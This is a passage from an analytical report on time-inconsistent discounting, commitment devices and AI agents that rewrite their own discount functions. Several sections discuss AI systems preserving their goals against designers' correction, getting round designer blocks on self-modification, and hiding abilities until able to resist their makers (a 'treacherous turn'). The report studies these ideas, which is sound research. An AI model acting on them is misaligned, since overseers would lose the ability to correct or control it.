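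Demand for the contracts to go more often fell when the researchers told some members how often they had really been to the gym and that members tend to overestimate this. This makes sense if people realised that they might miss the target and lose the $80. The researchers also estimated present bias from members' forecasts, their actual visits and what they would pay for a bonus per visit. The average β was 0.55, but members behaved as if they expected it to be 0.84. Neither actual nor expected β was related to who took the contracts.

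On these estimates, people who took the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average. Some missed their targets and paid the penalty, while others put off going and then crowded too many visits into the last days. A fixed subsidy per visit, offered to everyone, would have produced the same increase in exercise at a lower social cost.

These results do not overturn the study of the data-entry workers, who chose many times and whose choices matched their behaviour before payday. Carrera and colleagues note that earlier research is divided. Some studies, such as the Philippine savings trial, find more demand for commitment among people who seem more impatient, and others find less. A high take-up rate alone is therefore poor evidence that people understand their own inconsistency.

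### Why so few people buy it

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that companies sell very little protection against present bias, though they ought to be able to if the bias is common. One website that does sell commitment contracts, stickK, was founded by two economists and a student. In experiments, usually only a minority of people agree to bind themselves, and those who do, like Augenblick and colleagues' subjects, are rarely willing to pay much for it.

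Naivety partly explains why people refuse to commit themselves, but Laibson's calculations show that people who know themselves perfectly may also refuse. In his example, a person has an hour-long task to do, such as enrolling in a pension plan, and loses $5 for each day of delay. The effort costs $20 on average but varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of $11.55. The person has a β of 0.7 and can commit in advance to do the task on the first day, whatever the effort costs that day.

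A fully sophisticated person prefers not to commit. In Laibson's model with these numbers, she waits for a day when the effort costs less than about $14.70, which takes 2.7 days on average, and her total expected cost is about $16. Committing to do the task on day one would cost her $20 on average, because the effort might be high that day. A perfectly patient person would wait for a day below $20 and pay $15 on average, so procrastination costs her only about a dollar. Delay would have to cost nearly $11 a day before she chose to commit.

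A small setup cost removes most of the remaining demand. If a contract takes $5 worth of money and trouble to set up, people choose it only when the effort is very predictable or when both the uncertainty and the cost of delay are very large. A partly naive person, who expects a β of 0.85, sees even less to gain. Laibson calls commitment in such settings "a hothouse flower". He allows that other reasonable parameter values would make it worthwhile, and he expects free or nearly free commitments to attract some people. His model also covers only a task that someone does once, and a person who gives in to the same temptation every day for years has much more to lose.

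People may also get commitment without buying a commitment contract. Laibson (2018) argues in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that they join organisations that restrict their choices, such as employers that set fixed hours. Sophisticated people may join because of the restrictions. Naive people may join because existing members have done well, without knowing that the restrictions are the reason. A naive worker who would never pay for a contract to get out of bed may still accept a job that starts at nine.

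## Which discount function an agent would give its future self

Penalties and locked accounts change an agent's options but not its preferences. An agent that could edit its own discount function would have a better tool. For example, on Monday the agent with weights of 1/(1 + t) wants its Tuesday self to turn down 16 units and wait for 30 on Wednesday, unless an emergency makes the immediate reward worth 40. If the chance of an emergency is 10 percent, a penalty of 2 for taking the immediate reward gives an expected value of 10.9 by Monday's weights. If Monday's self could instead make Tuesday's self weigh the two days as Monday's self does, Tuesday's self would wait on an ordinary day and take the 40 in an emergency, without a penalty. The expected value would then be 11, the most any arrangement could achieve.

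Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier model of an agent that can change its own preferences to make them consistent. They attributed this to people's limited ability to change their own preferences, but a computer program might be less limited.

### Keeping the present weights

Suppose that on day 0 an agent can choose, without giving anything up, the discount weights it will use on every later day. Its successor is the same agent after the change. The agent still has its original weights, D(t), when it chooses, so it uses them to value the outcomes each possible successor would bring about.

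From day 0's point of view, the ideal successor would always pick the plan with the largest total when each date t has weight D(t). A successor that uses these weights does this. By Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the only others that do so in every possible situation are those whose weights are D(t) multiplied by a positive constant.

The agent would therefore adopt a fixed-origin discount function whose clock starts on the day of the change, and so become time-consistent. After m days, the successor's weight for a benefit t days further on is

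D(m + t)/D(m),

which is also the weight that Sozou's agent reaches without any rewriting, by learning from the survival of a reward how small the risk to it must be.

For the agent with weights of 1/(1 + t), this gives (1 + m)/(1 + m + t). Miller and Yampolskiy write the rewritten weights as

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the agent modified its preferences. The two versions differ only by the factor 1 + m, which is the same for every future date and so changes no choice. On Tuesday, m is 1, and the weights for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, as they were on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30. Miller and Yampolskiy also describe the change without a formula. The later self applies to each period whatever discount it believes its past self wanted at the time of the modification.

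How a successor discounts the future depends permanently on the day the agent rewrote itself. If one copy of the agent rewrites itself on day 0 and another on day 30, then on day 30 the first successor gives tomorrow a weight of 31/32 relative to today, while the second gives it 1/2. Each successor keeps the preferences its copy had on the day of the change.

### Why an exponential successor is worse

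A time-inconsistent agent has reason not to give its future self an exponential discount function. The constant discount rate would remove the inconsistency, but the future self would reliably carry out a different plan from the one the agent has now.

The weights the agent assigns on Monday fall by a different proportion each day. Wednesday has 2/3 of Tuesday's weight, Thursday has 3/4 of Wednesday's, and Friday has 4/5 of Thursday's. An exponential function has the same ratio every day, so no single δ can match them. This affects any plan that runs for several days. With logarithmic utility and 100 units to consume over four days, the agent plans on Monday to consume 48, 24, 16 and 12. An exponential successor with δ = 2/3, taking over on Tuesday with the remaining 52 units, would consume about 25, 16 and 11. With δ = 3/4, it would consume about 22, 17 and 13.

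The table tests six successors on three choices. The first two arise on Tuesday and the third on day 9, counting Monday as day 0.

| Successor | 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | 16 on Tuesday or 20 on Wednesday | 17 on day 9 or 20 on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Monday's self wants | 30 | 16 | 20 |
| Unchanged, 1/(1 + t) | 16 (wrong) | 16 | 17 (wrong) |
| Exponential, δ = 1/2 | 16 (wrong) | 16 | 17 (wrong) |
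| Exponential, δ = 2/3 | 30 | 16 | 17 (wrong) |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 30 | 20 (wrong) | 20 |
| No discounting | 30 | 20 (wrong) | 20 |
| Monday's weights kept | 30 | 16 | 20 |

An exponential successor can't get both the middle and last choices right, because the middle one requires a δ below 0.8 and the last one a δ above 0.85. In the middle choice, a successor that doesn't discount at all waits for 20 on Wednesday, but Monday's self prefers 16 on Tuesday, which it values at 8 compared with 6.67 for the 20. The agent would have done better in that choice by not modifying itself, because it would then have taken the 16.

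An agent has reason to keep the exact weights only if it doesn't know which choices lie ahead. If it were certain to face only the choice between 16 and 30, any δ above 8/15 would work just as well. The wider the range of choices it expects, the more it will lose by using an approximation.

### Whose weights decide

All this assumes that the agent judges its successors by its present weights. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational agent could not, by definition, choose to defer to its later self, because if it really preferred its future preferences, they would already be its present ones and it would have no inconsistency to remove. This holds for an agent whose preferences consist only of utilities on dates and weights for those dates. But an agent might also care intrinsically whether its later selves get what they then want. D(t) leaves out this present preference, and an agent that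 had it might choose a different successor.

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would normally try to preserve their utility functions, because a later self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. He allowed exceptions where a change would affect how other agents behave. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of a system that might face fewer threats if it visibly made itself hate giving in to blackmail. They extend the exception to time-inconsistent agents, whose later selves are in some sense other agents.

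It seems simpler to treat this kind of rewriting as a case of Omohundro's general rule, because an agent with a sliding discount function preserves its present ranking of dated outcomes by editing its code.

A rougher version of the result had appeared some years earlier on the forum LessWrong. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) suggested that a hyperbolic discounter able to modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and that its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life. The post also describes the opposite solution, in which the present self accepts the preferences of its future selves. Each of them will discount the next day steeply, so the present self comes to discount every day steeply, in line with the advice to "seize the day", and in the extreme it values only the present moment.

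If the agent in the table accepted its later selves' one-day weight for every day of delay, it would become exponential with δ = 1/2. That would also be consistent, but by Monday's weights it is no better than no change in any of the three choices. So consistency alone doesn't settle whether an agent becomes more or less patient. In the post, abramdemski suspects that a mind that only seeks consistency could settle at any discount rate, depending on other influences. To predict growing patience, one must also assume that the present self decides and gives up none of its weights.

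### How patience changes with age

At age m days, counted from the change, the successor gives a benefit t days away the weight D(m + t)/D(m). Dividing by D(m) does not affect the proportion by which the weights fall, so its discount rate at that delay is r(m + t). The successor therefore has the original schedule of rates with the first m days cut off, and it discounts the immediate future at r(m). If the original rate falls with delay, the successor grows more patient as it ages, and if the rate rises, it grows less patient.

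The next table covers six agents, using the report's opening illustrative settings where they apply. The rates are per day, for the immediate future.

| Weights on day 0 | Rate on day 0 | Rate at age 10 | Rate at age 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 3% | 3% | 3% | No change |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 0.9% | Falls towards zero |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.97 | 39% | 3% | 3% | 3% from the first day on |
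| Equal mixture of 10% and 1% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | Falls towards 1% |
| Constant horizon of 30 days | 0 | 0 | None | No weight on anything after day 29 |
| e^(−t²/200) | 0 | 10% | 100% | Rises without limit |

The exponential agent is the only one whose successor is identical to the agent it would have become anyway. Rewriting gains it nothing.

The hyperbolic agent's successor discounts at k/(1 + km). After about 23 days it is more patient at every delay than the exponential agent in the first row. For large m the rate is close to 1/m whatever k was, so the agent's starting impatience has little effect. An agent with k = 10 begins a hundred times more impatient than one with k = 0.1, yet after a thousand days both discount at about 0.1 percent a day.

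A quasi-hyperbolic agent would change its discount function once, to an exponential one. The extra penalty β applies equally to every date after day 0, so it cancels from all comparisons between those dates, and the successor's weights become 1, δ, δ² and so on. Not every present-biased agent would choose to become exponential, though someone who considered only the quasi-hyperbolic form could easily conclude that they all would.

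The mixture gives half its weight to a function that falls at 10 percent a day and half to one that falls at 1 percent. It could describe two partners who always give equal weight to each other's discounted lifetime utility. The fast-falling half soon counts for almost nothing, so by age 50 days the successor's rate is 1.1 percent. A mixture's rate falls towards the lowest rate in it. Martin Weitzman's government, which averages the constant rates that different experts recommend, would follow the same pattern if it fixed its schedule at the start. *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems* (Strulik 2017) gives the rate in Weitzman's case as μ/(1 + σ²t/μ), where μ is the mean of the recommended rates and σ their standard deviation. With a mean of 4 percent a year and a standard deviation of 3, the rate falls to about 1.2 percent after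 a century. It keeps falling towards zero because the formula gives some weight to rates arbitrarily close to zero.

If an agent with a constant horizon rewrites its discount function, its successor has a fixed deadline. The successor keeps the weights of day 0, so on day 20 it looks ahead only ten days, and after day 29 it has no preferences. Rewriting would also stop the agent that looked two steps ahead from putting off its reward forever. That agent would fix full weight on steps 1 and 2, collect 2/3 at step 2 as planned, and then be indifferent to everything. By its present weights it loses nothing, but a designer who wanted the program to keep working would count the indifference as a loss.

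The last row shows an agent whose discount rate rises with delay. On day 0 it barely discounts tomorrow, and if its function slides, it does the same every day. But its successor at age 30 gives the next day a weight of 0.74, so it won't wait a day unless the reward is at least a third larger. Rasmusen's saver had the opposite problem to procrastination, because he kept deferring spending he had looked forward to. He would use the same power to make himself spend on time.

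### Measuring a growing horizon

Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) measures how far ahead an agent effectively looks by the number of steps it takes to use up half of its remaining discount weight. For exponential discounting with δ = 0.97, this is about 23 steps at any age. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, it is half the time left, so it shrinks as the agent ages. For fixed-origin weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) on step k, or roughly 1/k², it is k steps at age k.

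Hutter finds this last kind of discounting appealing because nobody has to choose the agent's timescale in advance. He adds that people seldom seem to plan for more years ahead than about their current age. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a later work on agents that learn by trial and error, applies the same idea to any share of the weight. For an agent of age t with weights of 1/t², it puts 95 percent of the remaining weight within the next 19t steps, so at step 100 that span reaches about step 2,000. For the exponential agent, the span is 99 steps at every age.

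An agent whose horizon keeps growing comes to care about long-run averages. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 on one day, nothing for two days, 1 for three days, nothing for four, and so on, so its average reward approaches one half. Late in this sequence, the runs are much longer than an exponential discounter's horizon, and its valuation of the future swings between nearly 1 and nearly 0. The horizon of the agent with weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) covers more and more runs, so its valuation settles at one half. Hutter proves that whenever the long-run average and the limit of the discounted value both exist, they are equal. If the agent's horizon grows at least in proportion to its age, the limit exists whenever the average does.

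Lamont and colleagues tested a program that could take a reward of 4 at any step or work six steps for a reward of 1,000. They also ran it with fixed-origin weights of t^(−1.01). For about 100 steps it took only the small reward. It then alternated between the small reward and the task, with shorter and shorter spells on the small reward, and by the end of the 200 steps it was always working on the task. It earned a total of 15,412, and every action followed the plan it had made one step earlier.

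The simulated agent became more far-sighted over time, as the theory predicts, but it did so later than the theory implies. By the stated weights, the reward of 1,000 is worth about 164 at the first step, against less than 10 for six small rewards, so an exact planner would have started the task at once. The delay probably came from the program's approximate search, which samples possible futures. The researchers had to adjust this sampling because the weights become so small late in the run. The simulation is better evidence that a fixed-origin agent keeps to its plans than that it needs 100 steps to become far-sighted.

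### Slow investments

Growing patience changes which investments an agent will make. Suppose a one-off investment costs 1 unit immediately and pays 2 units 30 days later. The unmodified agent, with weights of 1/(1 + t), gives the payment a weight of 1/31 and values it at 0.065 units, so it refuses the investment no matter which day it is offered.

On Monday, though, it would like its later selves to accept. Valued from Monday, the same investment on day 40 costs 1/41, or 0.024, and pays 2/71, or 0.028. The rewritten agent acts on this. At age m it accepts if

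2/(31 + m) > 1/(1 + m),

which is true when m is greater than 29. It refuses up to day 28, is indifferent on day 29, and accepts from day 30 onwards. An exponential successor with δ = 0.97 would value the payment at 0.80 and refuse for ever.

More generally, the rewritten agent accepts an investment that turns 1 unit into G units after T days once its age exceeds T/(G − 1) − 1. A return of 10 percent over 30 days becomes acceptable after 299 days, and a return of 1 percent over the same period after about eight years. The agent eventually accepts any safe return above zero. As a rule of thumb, m years after the change the agent accepts short, safe investments that return more than 1/m a year, which is 10 percent after ten years and 2 percent after fifty.

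Risk limits this. If the investment has a 1 percent chance of failing each day, the expected payment falls to 1.48 units and the agent waits until day 62 to accept. At 3 percent a day, the expected payment is less than the cost, so the investment isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is.

Other successors become less willing to wait than the original agent. An agent with a constant horizon of 30 days would always pay 1 to receive 2 ten days later. Its rewritten successor does so through day 19 but refuses from day 20, because the 2 would then arrive after its deadline.

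A hyperbolic discounter's successor finds gathering resources more attractive as it ages. Acquiring land, savings, equipment or computing power means giving something up now for benefits that last a long time, and these resources are useful for almost any purpose the agent may later have. An agent that at first cares mostly about the current week may therefore become, by its own choice, one that builds up resources for decades. If a designer relied on steep hyperbolic discounting to keep a program uninterested in long projects, this protection would weaken over time if the program could rewrite its weights. A steep exponential rate would continue to protect against this, because an exponential agent has no reason to rewrite it.

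Strulik shows how the same weights affect a renewable resource, such as a fishery, when a planner uses them from the start. The planner's discount rate in year t is αβ/(1 + αt), regardless of when the decision is made. To make the comparison fair, Strulik matches this planner with an exponential one who puts the same initial value on a constant stream of benefits, which requires a constant rate of α(β − 1). With α = 0.1 and β = 1.5, the hyperbolic planner's rate starts at 15 percent a year, while the exponential planner's stays at 5 percent.

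If the stock can grow by at most 3 percent a year, the exponential planner gradually fishes it towards extinction. The hyperbolic planner seems more dangerous at first, but its discount rate falls below 3 percent in year 40, and from then on it benefits from keeping the stock alive. Strulik proves that the hyperbolic planner always ends up harvesting the largest catch the fishery can sustain. The proof assumes that people's utility would fall without limit if the stock ran out. It also assumes that the stock is never exhausted before the rate has had time to fall, which follows from the first assumption because no planner would then choose to run out on any particular date.

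### When the weights add up to infinity

Even Monday's agent is less short-sighted than it looks, because the daily weights of the standard hyperbolic function, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, have no finite sum. Their total passes 5 in less than three months, 10 after 34 years and 15 after about 5,000 years. More than half of the remaining weight lies beyond any given date, so Hutter's measure gives the agent an infinite horizon from the start.

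A gain that lasts for ever, however small, then outweighs any one-off loss. The agent that refuses to give up 1 unit now for 2 units in a month should give up 1 unit for a tenth of a unit every day for ever, although the discounted gains take 92 years to make up for the loss. At a hundredth of a unit a day, they would take vastly longer than the universe has existed. Nothing is sure to last that long, so in practice these conclusions depend on how the agent treats tiny chances of an enormous future.

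An infinite sum of weights can also leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose it can collect a single reward on any day it chooses, and the reward on day t is t units. By its day 0 weights, collecting is worth 1/2 on day 1, 2/3 on day 2 and 3/4 on day 3, and the value keeps rising with each later day. The rewritten agent is consistent, but it may never collect anything, because at every age it prefers to wait another day. A finite sum rules out cases like this when the size of the rewards has a limit, but not always when the rewards can grow without limit.

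Lattimore and Hutter give two ways to deal with the problem. One is to exclude environments in which the far future keeps a substantial discounted value, which in effect requires expected rewards to shrink over time. The other is to replace the standard function with 1/(1 + kt)^β, where β is slightly above 1, which has similar properties but a finite sum. Strulik requires β to exceed 1 for the same reason.

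When the discount weights have a finite sum, growing patience no longer depends on the future having infinite total value. Suppose an agent with k = 1 and β = 1.5 can give up 1 unit today for a tenth of a unit every day from tomorrow on. On day 0 it values that stream at only 0.16, so it refuses. If its discount function slides forward with it, it will refuse the same trade on every later day. A successor rewritten to keep the day-0 weights will start accepting the trade on day 5.

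## Whether the change would be made and would last

A hyperbolic discounter, judged by its present weights, does best to make those weights permanent. Theorists of artificial agents have usually predicted that an agent able to edit its own program would leave its goals alone. Omohundro described this drive to preserve goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference presentation, he gives the example of a system that loves books. If a malicious arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it now values.

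The talk lists three exceptions, and time inconsistency is not one of them. A system might have a utility function that refers to itself, for example one that rewards it for storing the number zero where its utility function used to be. It might save memory by deleting parts of the function it expects never to use. Or it might deter enemies by making itself want revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off.

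Omohundro's argument for preserving goals assumes that an agent with the same utility function has the same goals. This is not true of an agent with a sliding discount function, which measures delay from the current day. If the agent follows the instruction "weight a benefit t days away by 1/(1 + t)", then on Monday it prefers 30 on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it prefers the 16, even though the instruction hasn't changed. On Monday, the agent can preserve either the instruction or its current ranking, but not both, and Omohundro's reason for preserving goals favours the ranking.

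### Proofs that assume a constant rate

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proves a version of Omohundro's claim that also covers discounting. At each step, his agent picks an action and the program that will choose its next action. It values each pair by expected utility, discounted at a constant rate. Hibbard assumes that nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program, and that the agent switches programs only for a strict improvement.

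He argues by contradiction. If some other program were strictly better than the present one, it would have to do better after at least one of the agent's possible next observations. But after that observation the present program would choose the best action and the best successor available, so no other program could do better.

This last step of the argument works only if "best" means the same thing at the next time step as it does now. With a constant rate it does, because the discount factor cancels from both sides of the comparison. Hibbard's paper starts with a more general discount function, measured from the present, but he replaced it with a constant rate here to keep the formulas simple. If the agent discounts hyperbolically instead, its unaltered program will choose the 16 on Tuesday, but by Monday's weights a program that waits for the 30 is strictly better, so the agent would switch.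 Hibbard's proof that an agent will not alter its discounting therefore covers only agents with a constant rate, which have no reason to alter it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, also assume a constant discount rate, but they show that goal preservation requires more. The agent must foresee how a change to its program would affect its later choices, and it must judge the results by its present utility function. They call such an agent realistic. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug letting it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score. A realistic agent sees that its successor would play worse chess, and leaves the function alone. A hedonistic agent values the future by the utility function it will have then, so it makes the replacement and stops caring about chess.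 An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to its program, so it is indifferent to changes and may damage itself by accident.

All three kinds of agent have counterparts among hyperbolic discounters. The realistic agent corresponds to the sophisticated discounter, and the ignorant agent to the naive one, which sees no benefit in rewriting its discount function. A hedonistic agent that valued the future by its successor's discount weights would stop discounting if it expected a pleasant future, because that future adds up to more when every day counts in full. If it expected to be miserable, it would choose to care only about the present.

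### Six reasons an agent might not rewrite itself

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an artificial general intelligence might leave its inconsistent preferences unchanged, at least at first. The weight each reason deserves depends on how much the agent would gain by changing. Suppose the agent chooses every week between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, and takes the 16 each time unless it rewrites itself. By Monday's weights, rewriting itself is worth 2 units for the first week, 1.2 for the second and about 9.6 in total over a full year.

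The agent may be unable to change its discounting if its designers have blocked changes to its utility function, perhaps because they believed the function matched human needs. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. That is plausible for a very powerful system with a lot to gain, but it gives little reason to expect the same of weaker ones. If the agent discounts hyperbolically, a block that holds also preserves its discounting rule, so its ranking of dated rewards will keep shifting. Designers who want the agent to keep to its plans would have to correct the discount weights before blocking changes.

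An agent might lose utility simply by altering itself. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to a person who wants to marry someone extremely charitable but dislikes coming second to strangers. The person might not want to remove the dislike, since that would mean no longer minding neglect by someone they love. The comparison is weak, because the dislike is part of what the person wants now, whereas a hyperbolic agent gives up nothing it now wants by fixing its weights. An aversion to change itself could still stop the agent. An aversion worth 5 units would outweigh the first two weeks of gains but not a year of them. If the offers never stopped, the total gain would exceed any fixed aversion, because the gains shrink too slowly for their sum to have a limit. Omohundro adds that a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code might build another system to make the change.

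**Other ways to bind the later self.** Besides using locks and penalties, an agent could make its later self less intelligent or keep information from it. The weakened self might then defer to its past self, knowing what that self wanted and that its own judgement was poor. A little weakening would be enough if the two selves nearly agreed. Tuesday's self values the 30 at 15 and the 16 at 16, so it will follow Monday's instruction if it thinks that choosing for itself carries more than about a 6 percent chance of ending up with nothing. But a self that can't trust its judgement here will be worse at everything else too. Miller and Yampolskiy also concede that the method fails if the past self cannot foresee most of the situations that will arise. An ordinary penalty would bind the later self without weakening it if the past self can foresee them, and otherwise a rewrite is better because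 the later self keeps its full abilities for dealing with surprises.

**Waiting for freedom from human control.** A system might hide its ability to change itself until it was strong enough to resist its makers, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might tolerate its time inconsistency until then. But the reward for hiding is distant, and each later self has to keep to the plan. An agent with a sliding hyperbolic discount function is poorly suited to that, since any later self may prefer a smaller, sooner gain that would reveal its ability. If it could rewrite itself in secret, it would have good reason to do so before it began waiting.

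**Delay.** A rapidly self-improving AI might be reluctant to spend even a few nanoseconds on a rewrite, because the expansion of the universe puts some resources permanently out of reach every moment. This justifies only a short wait. Smaller, more ordinary burdens could cause a longer one, because a hyperbolic agent can put off the rewrite as it puts off other unpleasant tasks. Suppose rewriting takes 5 units of effort on the day the agent does it. By Monday's weights, waiting until Tuesday saves 2.5 units and forfeits only the 2 units to be gained from that week's offer. After Tuesday, there is no hurry until the following Monday, when the same calculation applies. An agent that knew it would keep taking the 16, but trusted itself to do the rewriting tomorrow, would never do it, although by its own weights a gain of 9.6 was worth 5 units of effort. If it realised that it would never get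 round to it, it would act at once. If the rewrite took less than 4 units of effort, it would act on the first Monday either way.

**No shared clock.** The rewritten weights depend on how much time has passed since the change, and under relativity that differs between observers moving at different speeds or in different gravitational fields. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AI that sends a copy of itself to another solar system at high speed. If 30 years pass at home and 10 for the traveller, then when the traveller returns, the copy at home gives the next year 97 percent of the present year's weight and the traveller gives it 92 percent. The agent could avoid this by specifying a clock when it rewrites itself, such as the calendar on Earth, provided both copies can work out what that clock reads.

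Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that a constrained later self might travel near the speed of light, or close to a black hole, to change how much time passes for it. Any agent that discounts by its own clock, even at a constant rate, has a motive to do this. At 87 percent of the speed of light, a 30-day wait on Earth lasts 15 days for the traveller. With δ = 0.97, that raises the weight on the reward from 0.40 to 0.63. A program that can reset the clock it discounts by has the same incentive to reset it.

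### Why the date of the change matters

A delay affects both when the agent becomes consistent and which weights it keeps, because whichever self makes the change fixes its own weights. If Monday's self leaves the rewrite to Tuesday's self, Tuesday's self will still take the 16. Whichever of them makes the change, the agent will wait for the 30 in later weeks, so Monday's self loses only 2 units in the first week.

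The two selves disagree about much more when the delay is longer. The agent that rewrote itself on day 0 began to accept the 30-day investment, which turned 1 unit into 2, on day 30. An agent that rewrites itself on day 100 will refuse it until day 130, and by the weights of day 0 every refusal from day 30 through day 129 is a mistake. Each self would therefore like to make the change before a later one does.

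The date of the change matters much less to a quasi-hyperbolic agent. Whenever it makes the change, its successor discounts at the same constant rate from the next day on, so the date only determines which day keeps the extra weight. The date matters far more to an agent with a constant horizon of 30 days, because it sets the last day the agent will ever care about. If the agent makes the change on day 100 instead of day 0, that last day is 129 instead of 29.

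Miller and Yampolskiy's formula measures time from the day of the change, but their discussion of relativity describes preferences that depend on the time since the agent was created. The two differ if the agent runs for a while before it can rewrite itself. Suppose it gains that ability on day 100. Weights counted from its creation would make the next day worth 99 percent as much as the present day, but on day 100 the agent actually values the next day only half as much. It would therefore choose to count from day 100. A designer who wants the agent to count from its creation has to install the fixed weights at the start.

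### Whether the change would last

An agent that has fixed its weights is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, so it has no reason to undo the change. If someone offered the rewritten agent its old sliding function on Tuesday, it would refuse, because it would foresee that it would then take the 16. Hibbard's proof also applies to this agent, even though its discount rate falls with age, because the proof requires only that the agent rank the remaining plans the same way at the next step.

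By contrast, an agent bound only from outside still measures delays from Tuesday when Tuesday comes, and it wants to escape the penalty for taking the 16. If it then gained the ability to rewrite itself, it would lock in Tuesday's weights and permanently disagree with Monday's arrangements. A designer who relies on penalties at first and allows self-modification later could therefore end up with an agent that never stops looking for ways to escape the penalties.

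An agent that has modified itself may not keep the change if it makes mistakes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) considers agents with a constant discount factor γ whose choices can be worse than the best available by a small amount, ε. Such an agent might choose a successor that behaves well for 200 steps and badly after that, because the later damage is tiny once discounted. In the worst case, the value lost from step t onwards is ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum possible loss. With γ = 0.97 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.2 at step 100 and reaches the maximum, about 33, by around step 270.

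Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do this badly, and they find that steeper discounting speeds up the deterioration. By the same reasoning, the worst-case loss for an agent with fixed weights of 1/(1 + t) would grow only in proportion to time, from about 1 after 100 days to 2.7 after 270. Its weights fall more slowly in the long run, so it discounts distant damage less.

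Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent that chooses perfectly but has the wrong constant discount factor. Being able to modify itself makes this agent neither worse nor better, because it sees no reason to change. An agent that protects its weights also protects any mistakes in them, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct its utility function. If its designers later decide that it discounts too steeply, or not steeply enough, they cannot count on it to help correct this.

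### How people become more patient

People can't edit their discount functions, but Strotz thought that most of them learn to replace the one they start with. He supposed that we are born overvaluing the near future, and that precommitment is seldom practical because the future is uncertain. Parents and social pressure therefore teach children to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. In some people the training changes their tastes, and they keep to their plans without effort, much like an agent that has rewritten its weights. Others only learn to behave consistently, like an agent bound from outside. They lapse when their original preferences briefly take over, and Strotz identified these lapses with splurges and binges.

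Strotz argued for the constant rate on the grounds that someone who can't commit controls only the present moment, so all that matters is how fast their discount function is falling right now. He concluded that such a person does best to discount everything at that rate. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 would then discount at 10 percent a day forever, whereas fixing its weights would make it steadily more patient.

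The argument does not hold in general, because Pollak showed in 1968 that with logarithmic utility a sophisticated person spends the same fraction of wealth as a naive one. That fraction depends on the discount weights for the person's entire remaining life, not just on the present rate. Strotz asked why the present rate should be the right one to teach, and left the question open. A hyperbolic discounter, judging by their present weights, would not choose a constant rate, so Strotz's account is best read as a theory of how other people change our time preferences. It rests mostly on everyday observation.

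Strotz's observation that people usually resolve to start restraining themselves later, after one more cigarette or one more weekend, fits self-modification better. The United States Army used to offer volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which suited men who wanted the security of the army but did not want to start serving right away. An agent that fixes its weights also puts off restraint until after the day of the change, since that day keeps its full weight.

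Economists have also modelled patience as something people choose to invest in. In *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1997), Becker and Mulligan describe a consumer who can make an effort to discount future utility less, for instance by spending time imagining it. The effort is worth more to someone who expects more future utility. Raising the weight on the future from 0.80 to 0.85 adds 5 units to the total for a person who expects 100 units of future utility, but only 1 for a person who expects 20. In the model, wealth can therefore make people more patient, and a high risk of death or a harmful addiction can make them less so. Becker and Mulligan claim that most of the evidence they discuss on saving and inequality fits the model, but richer people could be more patient for other reasons, and patience can also make people rich.

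The consumer in this model judges the effort by the new weights it produces. By the original weight of 0.80, a future worth 100 units is worth 80 with or without the effort, unless the new weight leads to different choices, and by the original weight those choices can't be better. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent likewise uses the new utility function to judge whether to replace its current one. The model makes more sense if imagining a pleasant future is itself enjoyable, since the consumer then gains something now. The model also shows that goal preservation depends on an assumption about how an agent evaluates changes to itself, which people may not satisfy.

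The best evidence that teaching can alter patience comes from a randomised trial in Turkish primary schools. Alan and Ertac's *Fostering Patience in the Classroom* (2017) tested a course that encouraged children to imagine their future selves and think ahead. The children's own teachers gave the lessons after training. The sample was third and fourth graders in 73 classes at 37 Istanbul schools (J-PAL, *Teaching Patience in Classrooms for Improved Student Decision-Making and Behavior in Turkey*). Children who took the course made more patient choices in tasks with real rewards, and the difference remained almost three years later. The results were similar in a second sample and with other measures of patience. Those who took the course were also significantly less likely to get a low grade for behaviour, which suggests that the lessons affected more than how they answered the researchers'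 questions.

What changed in these children is less clear. The lessons trained them to imagine the future, so they may only have formed a clearer idea of what a later reward would be like. In Gabaix and Laibson's model of noisy foresight, that alone would make them look more patient. More patient choices also don't show that the children had become more consistent over time, since a person can discount less and still give in when a reward is close. Similar programmes elsewhere have had mixed results, and they seem to work better on the young. In a Ugandan experiment, young people became much more patient, but adults were no more patient 15 months later than those who had not taken part.

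## Whether rationality requires a constant discount rate

Strotz thought that most people learn to plan at a constant rate. Many economists go further and treat a constant rate as the only rational one, so that anyone whose rate falls with delay is making a mistake. The philosopher Craig Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), thinks this standard has much weaker support than its users believe. He makes the best case for it he can, then argues that the case fails.

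### The case for a constant rate

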